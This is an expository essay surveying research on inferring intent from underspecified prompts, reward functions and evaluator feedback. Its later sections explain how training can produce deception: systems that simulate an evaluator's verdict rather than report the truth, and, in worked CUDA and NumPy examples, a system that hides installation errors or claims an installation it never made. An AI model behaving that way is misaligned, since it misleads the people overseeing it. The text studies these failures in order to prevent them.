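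People also leave things out because they haven't thought of them. This is common among developers who write prompts, the standing instructions that tell an application's language model how to behave. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) describes a prompt for a travel adviser that covers tone and budget but omits visa requirements. Developers usually start with a short prompt, look at some outputs, and add an instruction when they see something wrong, so they may not discover that they want visa reminders until they notice one is missing.

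Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must read to notice such a problem. If a proportion r of requests make the requirement relevant, the model violates it in a proportion v of those, and the developer notices a proportion d of the violations, then the number needed to notice one with probability p is

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × d)

If visas matter for 20% of requests, the model omits them in half of those, and the developer notices every omission, the developer needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of noticing one. A developer who reads only ten has a 65% chance. If this developer would add a reminder after noticing the problem, a prompt without one is 2.9 times as likely from a developer who doesn't want visas mentioned as from one who does. But if the model forgets visas only one time in 20, ten outputs would reveal the problem just 10% of the time,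 so the missing reminder is almost no evidence about what the developer wants, even though the requirement may still be important to a traveller whom the airline turns away.

### Goals written for particular situations

A learner therefore needs to know which situations the author considered before using an omission as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. In its example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, and her reward function includes no penalty for lava. A robot that follows the reward function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

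Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should treat the written reward function as an observation about what Alice wants, instead of as its definition. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour *in the environment they have in mind*. The probability that a designer writes a reward function w̃, given the true reward w\* and the intended environment M, is

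P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w\*. A lava penalty would have made no difference in the places Alice considered, so she had no reason to include one, and its absence says nothing about whether she wants the robot to avoid lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with pragmatic inference. The designer takes the place of the speaker, and the reward function takes the place of the words.

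The flight example shows how the intended environment matters. Suppose an assistant picks at random among the flights a booking rule allows, and the user can write the rule as either "under $500" or "under $500 and lands before the meeting". Under the stronger reading, an on-time flight is worth 2 and a late one 0. Under the weaker reading, every flight under $500 is worth 2. If the user has all 100 flights in mind, the short rule will produce an on-time flight only 20% of the time, so its expected reward under the stronger reading is 0.4, compared with 2 for the longer rule.

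With β = 1, a user who meant the stronger reading would write the short rule 17% of the time, and a user who meant the weaker one would write it 50% of the time, so the short rule favours the weaker reading 3 to 1. For a more careful user, with β = 3, the ratio is about 61 to 1. But if the user wrote the rule for the website that hides late flights, both rules would always produce an on-time flight, so the ratio would be 1 however careful the user was. If that website later starts showing late flights, the assistant shouldn't assume that the rule permits them.

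A developer can gather more evidence by stating the goal separately for different situations. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a reward function for each training environment, and the learner combines them as independent evidence about the true reward. A second rule written for an unfiltered website could show whether late flights are acceptable, which can't be determined from the rule for the filtered one.

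To act under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples reward functions that are still plausible and chooses the route with the best worst-case reward among them. In simulations on grid maps, this kept the robot out of lava that Alice hadn't mentioned. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed during design later disagreed, so that some squares registered as target on one and grass on the other. A robot that took the reward function literally went to those squares, while the cautious robot went to a target identified by both sensors. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was likely to mistake some of the lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer Alice's goal from these classifications, which made it harder to work out what she wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

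When the weaker reading is correct, this caution restricts the assistant's choices needlessly. In the flight example, a late flight is worth 0 under the worst plausible reading and an early one is worth 2, so the assistant will always choose an early flight if one exists, even though nothing in the rule supports the stronger reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, noting that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They suggest that it could use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

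When every option is uncertain, a cautious robot's choice depends on the baseline it compares them with. If its designers fix the value of its starting position at zero, it will tend to stay where it is. In the tests, comparing each route with typical behaviour in the training environment worked better, probably because the new maps closely resembled the training maps. For a booking assistant, the choice of baseline might determine whether it books a late flight or no flight.

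The method also requires a list of possible reward functions that includes something close to the true one. It can detect a missing lava penalty only if it can represent such a penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model designers' mistakes as random, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

### How far an instruction extends

Alice's robot knows which environment she designed its reward for, but a listener usually has to guess which situations a speaker has in mind. A user who says "Book the 7 a.m. flight" may be choosing a flight for this trip only, or may prefer morning flights in general. Applying the instruction to every future trip is a stronger reading than applying it once.

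Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, study this problem using a guide who advises mushroom pickers. The value of a mushroom depends on its colour and texture. For example, green adds 2 points and spots add 1. The guide sees one patch with three mushrooms and may know that the picker will visit other patches alone. An *instruction* tells the picker to take a particular type of mushroom, while a *description* states how much one feature is worth. If H is the number of patches the guide has in mind, the guide chooses words to maximise

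(1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

(The shorter of the two mushroom papers omits the division by H, but this doesn't affect which words are best.) In simulations, guides who cared only about the current patch often gave instructions, and guides with longer horizons gave descriptions. A description like "green is worth 2" helps in any patch with a green mushroom, while an instruction like "take the spotted green one" helps only if the patch has a spotted green mushroom.

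A pragmatic listener can use this pattern to infer what the guide values, but if it wrongly assumes a long horizon, it treats advice about one patch as a general lesson. Sumers and colleagues simulated this by pairing a guide who cared only about the current patch with a listener who assumed a longer horizon. The listener overgeneralised and did worse on later patches than one that took the advice literally. A listener that was unsure about the horizon, and inferred it together with the values, avoided this loss but drew weaker conclusions.

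*How to talk so AI will learn* tested the same listeners on advice from people. After exclusions, 99 participants each advised 28 imaginary tourists who would visit one, two or four mushroom patches (2,772 pieces of advice in total). A tourist who always picked the best mushroom would have averaged 1.75 points per patch.

| How the listener interpreted the advice | Average reward in future patches |
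|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assumed the guide had one patch in mind | 0.83 |
| Assumed the guide had four patches in mind | 0.91 |
| Knew how many patches the tourist would visit | 0.93 |
| Inferred how many patches the guide had in mind | 0.94 |

Assuming too broad a purpose hurt performance much less here than in the simulation. The listener that always assumed four patches did slightly worse than the one that inferred the number, but it still did better than the literal listener. About two thirds of the advice was for tourists who would visit more than one patch, so a broad purpose was often the right assumption. Inferring the number of patches even worked slightly better than being given the tourist's itinerary, because participants didn't always choose their words as the model predicted.

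Pragmatic inference raised the average reward by 0.42 points for the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The gain is large partly because the literal listener picked at random whenever the recommended mushroom was missing, so almost any sensible inference would have helped. For descriptions, the literal meaning was more accurate because participants nearly always told the truth, whereas the pragmatic model assumed that guides would exaggerate if that led to better choices. When a guide said that spots were worth 1 point, for example, the model assigned a substantial probability to their being worth 2.

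An assistant could make the same mistake by looking for hidden meaning in a request that already states everything the user wants. If a user writes "under $500, and I don't mind when it lands", the assistant has little reason to infer a preferred arrival time.

### What the choice of words reveals

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, study similar inferences in flight booking. Suppose the only JetBlue flight is also the most expensive, and the user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The user could have said "the expensive flight" but named the airline, which suggests that the airline matters more. The user might still prefer a cheaper JetBlue flight if one were available. An assistant that considered only which flight the user chose might instead conclude that the user likes expensive flights.

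Their model assumes that speakers have two aims, and combines them as follows:

P(words | preferences) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is higher for words that lead the listener to the right flight now, and P_reward is higher for words that describe the user's preferences. Lin and colleagues tested the model on conversations in which one person received a made-up set of preferences about airlines, prices and other features, and another had to book suitable flights. They then measured how often each model picked the best of three flights in new situations, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

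A model that used only the flights people referred to was right 52.8% of the time. One that used only what the words suggested about preferences was right 57.8% of the time, and one that used both was right 59.1% of the time. The words therefore contained information that the choices didn't. The combined model still did slightly worse than one given three of the eight preferences and no information about the rest (60.2%). The test games were the ones in which the pairs had scored highest, so ordinary conversations might be less informative.

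The words alone don't always show whether a condition is part of the goal or just helps the listener find the right option. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may express two lasting preferences, or "JetBlue" may only identify which cheap flight the speaker wants. A model that knew whether to rely on the choice or on the description in each round would have reached 62.9%.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

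Pragmatic inference assumes that people choose their words or actions to inform the listener. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if they don't. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person walk along the pavement. If both surfaces are allowed, a person who is just trying to get somewhere will use each one half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot that grass is allowed will always walk on the grass.

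Suppose "stay off the grass" and a rule that allows walking on grass are equally likely at first. "Stay off the grass" is the stronger reading because it permits fewer routes. After seeing a person on the pavement, a robot that assumes they are just walking gives this reading a probability of 67%. If the robot instead assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain of the stronger reading, because a teacher would have shown that grass was allowed if it were.

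If the person was teaching, the first robot leans toward the right conclusion, but too weakly. If the person was just walking and grass is allowed, the second robot has an even chance of becoming certain of a rule that doesn't exist. Inferring a preference from the absence of late flights in a user's examples carries the same risk if the user never thought of the examples as a way to teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. Let H₀ be a person who acts normally and H₁ one who teaches, let R₀ and R₁ be robots that expect each kind of behaviour, and let U be the reward that person and robot share. Then

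U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best possible response to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher adapts to R₀ and does at least as well with it as someone who acts normally. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to someone who acts normally. Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't. The proof doesn't show how large the difference is, and it relies on teachers knowing what helps the robot and on the robot having accurate models of both kinds of person.

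To test this with real behaviour, Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. As predicted, a robot that assumed people were teaching when they weren't inferred the rules less accurately than a robot that assumed they weren't teaching when they were. More surprisingly, even when people *were* trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

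A likely explanation is that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation harms a robot that expects teaching more than it harms one that doesn't. Estimating how much each person was teaching didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their goals.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the mushroom experiment, where pragmatic listeners did better than literal ones, because the two studies define "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers goals from behaviour but does not assume that the person is teaching. The literal mushroom picker infers nothing from an instruction except which mushroom to take. The mushroom guides' choice between instructions and descriptions also revealed how broadly they were thinking, which a path across coloured tiles may not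 do. An assistant can therefore reasonably infer why a user chose a flight without assuming that the user meant the choice as a lesson.

### How often language models meet unstated requirements

Language models may meet an unstated requirement because it matches how they usually respond. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), they collected 20 plausible requirements. They wrote prompts that stated ten and left out the other ten, then used automated checks to see which of the 20 the outputs met. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if a model met it at least 98% of the time.

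| Type of unstated requirement | Share of cases in which the model guessed it |
|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Came from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |

The 41.1% reflects a strict threshold, not the average rate at which models met these requirements. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met an average of 59.5% of unstated requirements and 83.6% of stated ones. They reached the 98% threshold for 25.1% of the unstated requirements.

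Models guessed common conventions, such as starting with a summary, much more often than requirements that matter only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather. The checks also counted these conditional requirements as met whenever they didn't apply, so the models' low score on them is probably still too high. An arrival time is also a conditional requirement, since it matters only to travellers who need to be somewhere by a certain time.

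Three people reviewed most of the candidate requirements. The researchers kept those that at least one reviewer considered important, along with all the requirements that came from existing prompts. The study therefore measures how well models' habits match a list of things users might plausibly want, not how well models identify what a particular user wants. Some requirements also conflict. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement reduced compliance with the other by more than 5%. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handled errors. Acting on an unstated requirement can therefore make a model do worse at what the user asked for.

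Changes between versions of the same model suggest that default behaviour explains much of models' success at meeting unstated requirements. Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce easily skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The requirements were the same for both versions, and only the model's default behaviour had changed. Across model updates, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones.

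The main results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The most successful of the three, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements. But *AM-Bench* reported in 2026 that compliance fell by 73 points when instructions left out a constraint or made it ambiguous, which suggests that the problem persists. None of these figures shows whether a model failed to recognise what the user wanted or recognised it and didn't act on it.

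An application can also fill in missing details before the model responds. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work by Sarkar and colleagues on a system that improved responses by rewriting users' instructions to make up for what they left out. Such a system still has to decide whether the user left a detail out because it was obvious or because it didn't matter.

Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by stating everything they want, but models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many. They met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When prompts stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state and leaves out many that the model already meets. It improved average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts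 by more than 40%.

A developer who uses such a program still wants everything on the original list. The shortened prompt omits some requirements because the current model meets them without being told. If the developer switches to a model that treats the omissions as permission to ignore those requirements, it will follow the weaker reading of the prompt even though the developer meant the stronger one.

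## Feedback from evaluators who cannot tell the readings apart

A developer who forgot to ask for visa reminders can notice that they are missing by reading enough outputs. Some faults are much harder to see, like the flaw in the earlier code example, which was too subtle for the engineer to find. The engineer usually wants a system that reports whether code works, not one that predicts the engineer's verdict, though a team that wants to forecast which code will pass its own reviews would want the prediction.

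### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues called the problem in their diamond example *eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked for a training method that would make an AI system report what it knows, however the training had shaped its internal workings. A fact is latent for people who can't observe it directly, as the diamond's location was for viewers of the doctored video.

Friedl and colleagues add that the facts that matter are those latent for the person who asks the question, and that a system may know more about them for two reasons. The first is that it may have better access. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody identified it by sight until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in 1846. An AI system may similarly be able to observe what the person can only infer. The second is that it may understand the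 same information better. A drone and its operator can receive identical laser measurements of a room, but the drone turns them into shapes and distances while the operator sees a meaningless cloud of points.

Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that the honest answers and the true ones are the same for a capable enough system with enough information. But people can only reward the answers they believe to be true, so trying to reward true answers may not produce an honest system.

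Economists have long known how to design incentives that reward honesty. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. This works because the winner actually gets the item. A trained system, however, would have to keep giving honest answers after the rewards had stopped, so its honesty would have to come from the goal it has acquired rather than the incentive it faces at the time.

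### When every label is correct

Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs and gets every one right. A system that reports the truth matches all 1,000 labels, and so does an evaluation simulator, which reports what the engineer would say.

Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let 𝒮 be the set of conditions available for training, such as short programs with no subtle faults. The training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if

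best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ, for every σ in 𝒮.

This resembles the observational equivalence defined earlier, except that here the two goals reward the same behaviour, rather than leading the people who hold them to produce the same data.

Their Lemma 1 assumes that a training method might produce any system that performs optimally in training, and that under some conditions outside 𝒮, pursuing Ũ gives very bad results by the standard of U. It follows that the method may produce a system that pursues Ũ under those conditions, which is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*. The proof uses a system that pursues Ũ everywhere. Its policy is also optimal for U under every condition in 𝒮, so it performs optimally in training. Under the new conditions it remains just as competent, but at the wrong task.

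Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to evaluators. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under at least one other condition, and that the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Perfect labels are not enough to rule this out, however many there are.

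### When the mistakes are predictable

Now suppose the engineer mislabels 20 of the 1,000 programs because they crash when given an empty file and the engineer never thinks to check for that. The truthful system matches 980 labels, while the simulator still matches all 1,000.

The unintended reading therefore fits the data better. If, under either reading, a label has a 2% chance of differing from the prediction, each mislabelled program favours the simulator by 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. Four such programs would outweigh prior odds of a million to one in favour of the truthful reading. Labelling another 9,000 programs in the same way would make this worse by adding about 180 more such mistakes.

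Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*, meaning that under some training condition, a system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Every system that is optimal on the training objective is then an evaluation simulator. Training that produces an optimal system must therefore go wrong, whereas Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may go wrong.

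The number of mistakes matters less than how predictable they are. In each row below, the engineer makes 20 mistakes, all of them on programs that crash on empty files:

| Programs with this fault | How often the engineer misses it | Labels matched by telling the truth | Labels matched by calling these programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 980 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 80% | 980 | 995 |
| 50 | 40% | 980 | 970 |

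In the last row the engineer usually catches the fault, so even a system trained only to match labels matches the most by giving the true verdict. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, don't change this, because no system can predict which programs they will affect. Both points apply to systems that give a single verdict on each program, as Friedl and colleagues assume. A system that reports probabilities could fit the labels in the last row better by giving each of the 50 programs a 40% chance of being correct, although all of them are faulty.

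Theorem 5.1 relies on Richens and Everitt's result that a system able to perform optimally under a wide enough range of conditions must have learned how its environment works. The simulator can therefore work out that the program crashes, but it reports that the program is correct because that answer earns the reward.

The theorem also applies only to environments in which the system makes one decision, its answer affects nothing except its reward, and the best policy depends on the circumstances, and it holds for almost all of these. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question means the same thing to both. A real system may also fall short of the optimum. If it never noticed the engineer's blind spot, it could not match the last 20 labels, so the pressure to simulate the engineer is strongest on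 the most capable systems.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. By the paper's definition, a method is indifferent between two systems if it might output either one *for all the developers know*. The theorem would therefore still apply to a method that nearly always produced honest systems if nobody could establish that it did. Which kind of system training favours is an empirical question.

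The theorem also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Developers who could see how a system arrived at its answers might be able to tell whether it was assessing the program or predicting the engineer. Friedl and colleagues hope researchers will use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, to give feedback on how systems reach their answers. But a network may not hold beliefs in any form that people can read.

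Another option is to give evaluators better tools so that training can include harder cases. If the engineer runs every program on an empty file, the 20 mistakes disappear, and training on the correct labels for those programs penalizes any system that predicts the old verdicts. But the theorem then applies to the better-equipped engineer. As long as some fault outside the training data would still fool the engineer, training may produce a system that simulates the engineer's new verdicts. Friedl and colleagues doubt that everything people want to ask about will ever be directly observable.

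Developers could also use the system only for questions that the evaluator answers reliably. The two readings agree on those questions, so the ambiguity does no harm, but the system's extra knowledge is of little use.

Developers could also allow for evaluators' mistakes when interpreting their feedback. If developers know that the engineer never thinks about empty files, they needn't treat the 20 labels as evidence that the engineer likes programs that crash.

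### Raters who see only part of what happened

Interpreting feedback in this way requires a model of how evaluators form their judgements. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) provides one for preference comparisons. In this model the evaluators lack information about the system, whereas in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context the learner lacked information about the evaluators. For example, a user may see a chatbot's answer but not the web pages it consulted, or may read a log that leaves out some of what the system did.

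In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and compares the expected rewards under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. It therefore learns how good each course of action looks, and trains the system to look good. For any strategy,

apparent score = true score + overestimation − underestimation,

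where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater overrates or underrates the results.

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the strategy that is really best. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if it increases the rater's overestimation and achieves a higher apparent score. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the rater's underestimation but achieves a lower true score. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser describing last week's work. This keeps the adviser better informed but makes the meeting less useful, because 15 minutes would be enough for the update and the rest could go on planning.

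They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the same events always produce the same observations, the strategy that looks best isn't actually the best, and the actual best strategy isn't among those that look best. The strategy that looks best then has a lower true score but a higher apparent score than the actual best one. By the equation above, it must therefore produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

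In their first example, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log, and the system can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace. Suppose that stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a successful installation brings the total to 11, a visible failure brings it to −4 and a hidden failure to −5. The installation works half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the system is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure, and so values that log at −2.

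| Strategy after installing the drivers | True average score | Apparent average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater, even though the rater would rather see them. Showing errors would look better only if the rater were at least 83% sure that seeing no errors meant a failure had been hidden.

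Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always help. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the best strategy is to stop after the drivers. But stopping always leaves the suspicious log, while a hidden attempt leaves that log 90% of the time and shows a success the other 10%. The hidden attempt looks better than stopping however suspicious the rater is, so standard RLHF never trains the system to stop. A very suspicious rater only makes the system attempt the installation openly, which shows that it isn't hiding a failure.

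The second example involves installing NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves no message, but the system can print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Scores are relative to stopping after installing Python. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, and a visible failure −1. Half of all attempts succeed.

| Strategy after installing Python | True average score | Apparent score if the rater is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent score if the rater is 10% sure |
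|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When a rater cannot tell a quiet installation of NumPy from no installation, the system learns different behaviour depending on how much the rater trusts it. If the rater believes its reports, it learns to claim that it installed NumPy without doing so. A sceptical rater teaches it to print the long installation log as proof. The system then follows "install NumPy and prove it", which is a stronger reading than "install NumPy", even though the rater would have preferred a quiet installation.

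These failures depend on the rater's beliefs staying fixed while the system's strategy changes. If the rater knew which strategy the system was using and reasoned perfectly, they would interpret silence correctly on average, and apparent and true scores would match. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic. Their experiments used simulated raters, and the trained systems switched strategy where the formulas predicted, apart from four exceptions in the NumPy example. This supports the calculations but doesn't test whether real people form beliefs as the simulated raters did.

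### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

Suppose the developers know precisely what the rater believes on seeing each log. Let G be the true score of each course of action, and let B be the operation that converts these scores into the averages the rater expects. With unlimited comparisons, the rater's choices reveal BG up to a constant. If some change G′ to the scores leaves every expected average as it was, so that

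BG′ = 0,

then G and G + G′ produce exactly the same choices. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes that a reward function could produce the *ambiguity* of the feedback. Unlike potential shaping, the changes in this set can affect which strategy is best.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system had turned off error messages. If the rater thinks both equally likely, a learner can infer from their choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. The true values are 11 and 11, but 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off would fit equally well. A learner that adopted those values would score hiding errors at 8 on average and showing them at −1.5. In one of the experiments, a learner that knew the simulated rater's exact beliefs still learned to hide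 errors.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears, even though the rater can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. Trying to install NumPy without Python always fails visibly, so by comparing that with doing nothing, the rater reveals that a failure is worth 1 less than stopping. This puts stopping after Python at 1 more than a visible failure after Python. The trusting rater values the silent log at 5.5 more than such a failure. If x is how much better a quiet success is than a failure, then

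5.5 = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x,

so x = 6, and a quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping, as it should be. The learner has worked out the value of something the rater never saw. But the calculation assumes that a failure costs the same with Python as without it. If failures after Python were worse for some reason, the comparison wouldn't reveal the value of stopping.

Lang and colleagues tested four cases from the two examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong strategy in all four, and a learner that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the best one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. Knowing the rater's beliefs can even make the outcome worse. In another of their examples, some of the reward functions that remain possible lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

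When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the developers' model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters ask the system what it did. That would fill the gaps in the log only if the system answered honestly, and getting it to do so is the problem Christiano and colleagues set out to solve.

### Modelling beliefs feature by feature

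*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people who read a log think about a limited number of features, rather than working out a probability for every possible sequence of events behind it. The paper mentions an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera, and evaluators who watched the video approved because it appeared to be holding the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as support for grasping the ball, not for hovering in front of the camera.

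In this model, the true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator's verdict is the same sum, but over the features the evaluator *believes* are present. If the developers know both the real features and the believed ones, they can work out the weights from the verdicts and apply them to the real features.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an engineer scores programs on four features: validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. Suppose the engineer gives 3 points to a program they believe is valid but has none of the other features, and 4 points to one they believe is valid and simple. Validity is then worth 3 points and simplicity 1, and scoring a program with a syntax error reveals the weight of syntax errors in the same way. But the first program also contains a vulnerability that the engineer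 missed. The engineer's scores don't depend on how much they care about vulnerabilities, so the weight of vulnerabilities could be −5 or +5. A learner could pick the positive weight and reward insecure code.

One more program can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the engineer sees another valid program, notices its vulnerability and rates it −2. A vulnerability must then be worth −5, so the learner can correct the earlier rating from 3 to −2, even if the engineer never realises it was a mistake. A learner that didn't model the engineer's beliefs would have two programs with the same features, one rated 3 and the other −2, and couldn't tell which rating to trust.

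Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity about the true value of any outcome. This holds whenever every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. Background knowledge can make up for a missing example. A learner might need a child's ratings of four stories to find out how much the child likes each of four features, but three of those ratings are enough if the learner already knows that the child dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as they like scary scenes.

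The result depends heavily on which features are on the list. If somebody added "the engineer would approve" as a fifth feature, a goal that gave weight only to that feature would explain every verdict perfectly, including the 3 points for the program with the overlooked vulnerability. That is the evaluation simulator's goal, so the ambiguity would return. The method recovers what the engineer cares about because the original list builds in the assumption that they care about the code and not about their own opinion of it. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it doesn't come from the feedback.

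Developers will seldom know an evaluator's features and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can be enough if it *covers* the correct one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and verdicts that the correct model allows. If the broader model is also complete, it leads to the right values. However, it never leaves less ambiguity than the correct model and may leave more.

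They illustrate this with a robot hand that presses a button on a small grid, watched by an evaluator who sees the scene only from below and doesn't care about its orientation. A model that treats each orientation as a separate situation recovers the right values if it requires mirrored and rotated situations to have equal rewards. Without that requirement, it could reward pressing the button in one position and penalise it in the mirrored position. The error would never show up in the evaluator's verdicts because both positions look the same from below.

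To build such a model in practice, they suggest replacing the list of features with the internal representations of a large AI model. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. Developers might prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that could have similar blind spots. Where evaluators simply lack information, the same model could serve both purposes, provided that it was given only the information they had when standing in for them. The developers would fit weights that predict the evaluators' verdicts from the second version's representations, then apply those weights to the first version's representations.

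Lang and Forré call this proposal preliminary and did not test it. They call imitating evaluators' beliefs its most speculative part, because a model that can write what a person would say may not represent the situation internally as that person does.

Their method also can't recover a preference about a bad feature that can occur but that evaluators never believe is present, unless background knowledge supplies that preference. If the engineer never recognises a crash on an empty file, a learner can't infer from their verdicts how much they mind such crashes, however accurate its model of their beliefs. If they recognise one and reject the program, a learner with an accurate model could infer that they would have rejected the 20 programs they passed.

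## Collecting evidence where the readings disagree

A developer who knows that the engineer never tries programs on an empty file can show the engineer a program crashing on one and ask for a verdict. That verdict may be more informative than thousands of ordinary ones, because the two readings disagree about this case.

### How much one question can reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the stronger reading has probability p and the weaker one has the rest, the uncertainty between them is

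H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at even odds and 0 once one reading is certain. The information in a question is the amount by which its answer reduces this uncertainty on average.

Suppose the odds are even and the assistant asks whether a particular flight under $500 would be acceptable:

| Flight in the question | How often the answer is wrong | Chance of "yes" if the stronger reading is right | Chance of "yes" if the weaker reading is right | Information |
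|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Never | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| On time | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Late | Never | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Late | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Late | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

In the fourth row, the answer leaves one reading with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the question has reduced the uncertainty by 0.53 bits.

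A single answer about a late flight shifts the odds between the two readings by a factor of 9, even if such answers are wrong 10% of the time, whereas a thousand answers about on-time flights don't shift them at all. This applies when the assistant picks the flights. Flights that the user chose unprompted may carry information by the size principle.

More candidate readings require more questions. If "direct" is a third reading and all three are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a question about a single flight can resolve at most 0.92 bits. Asking "does anything matter to you besides the price?" could resolve all the uncertainty at once if the user thinks of the right condition.

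### Watching people in several environments

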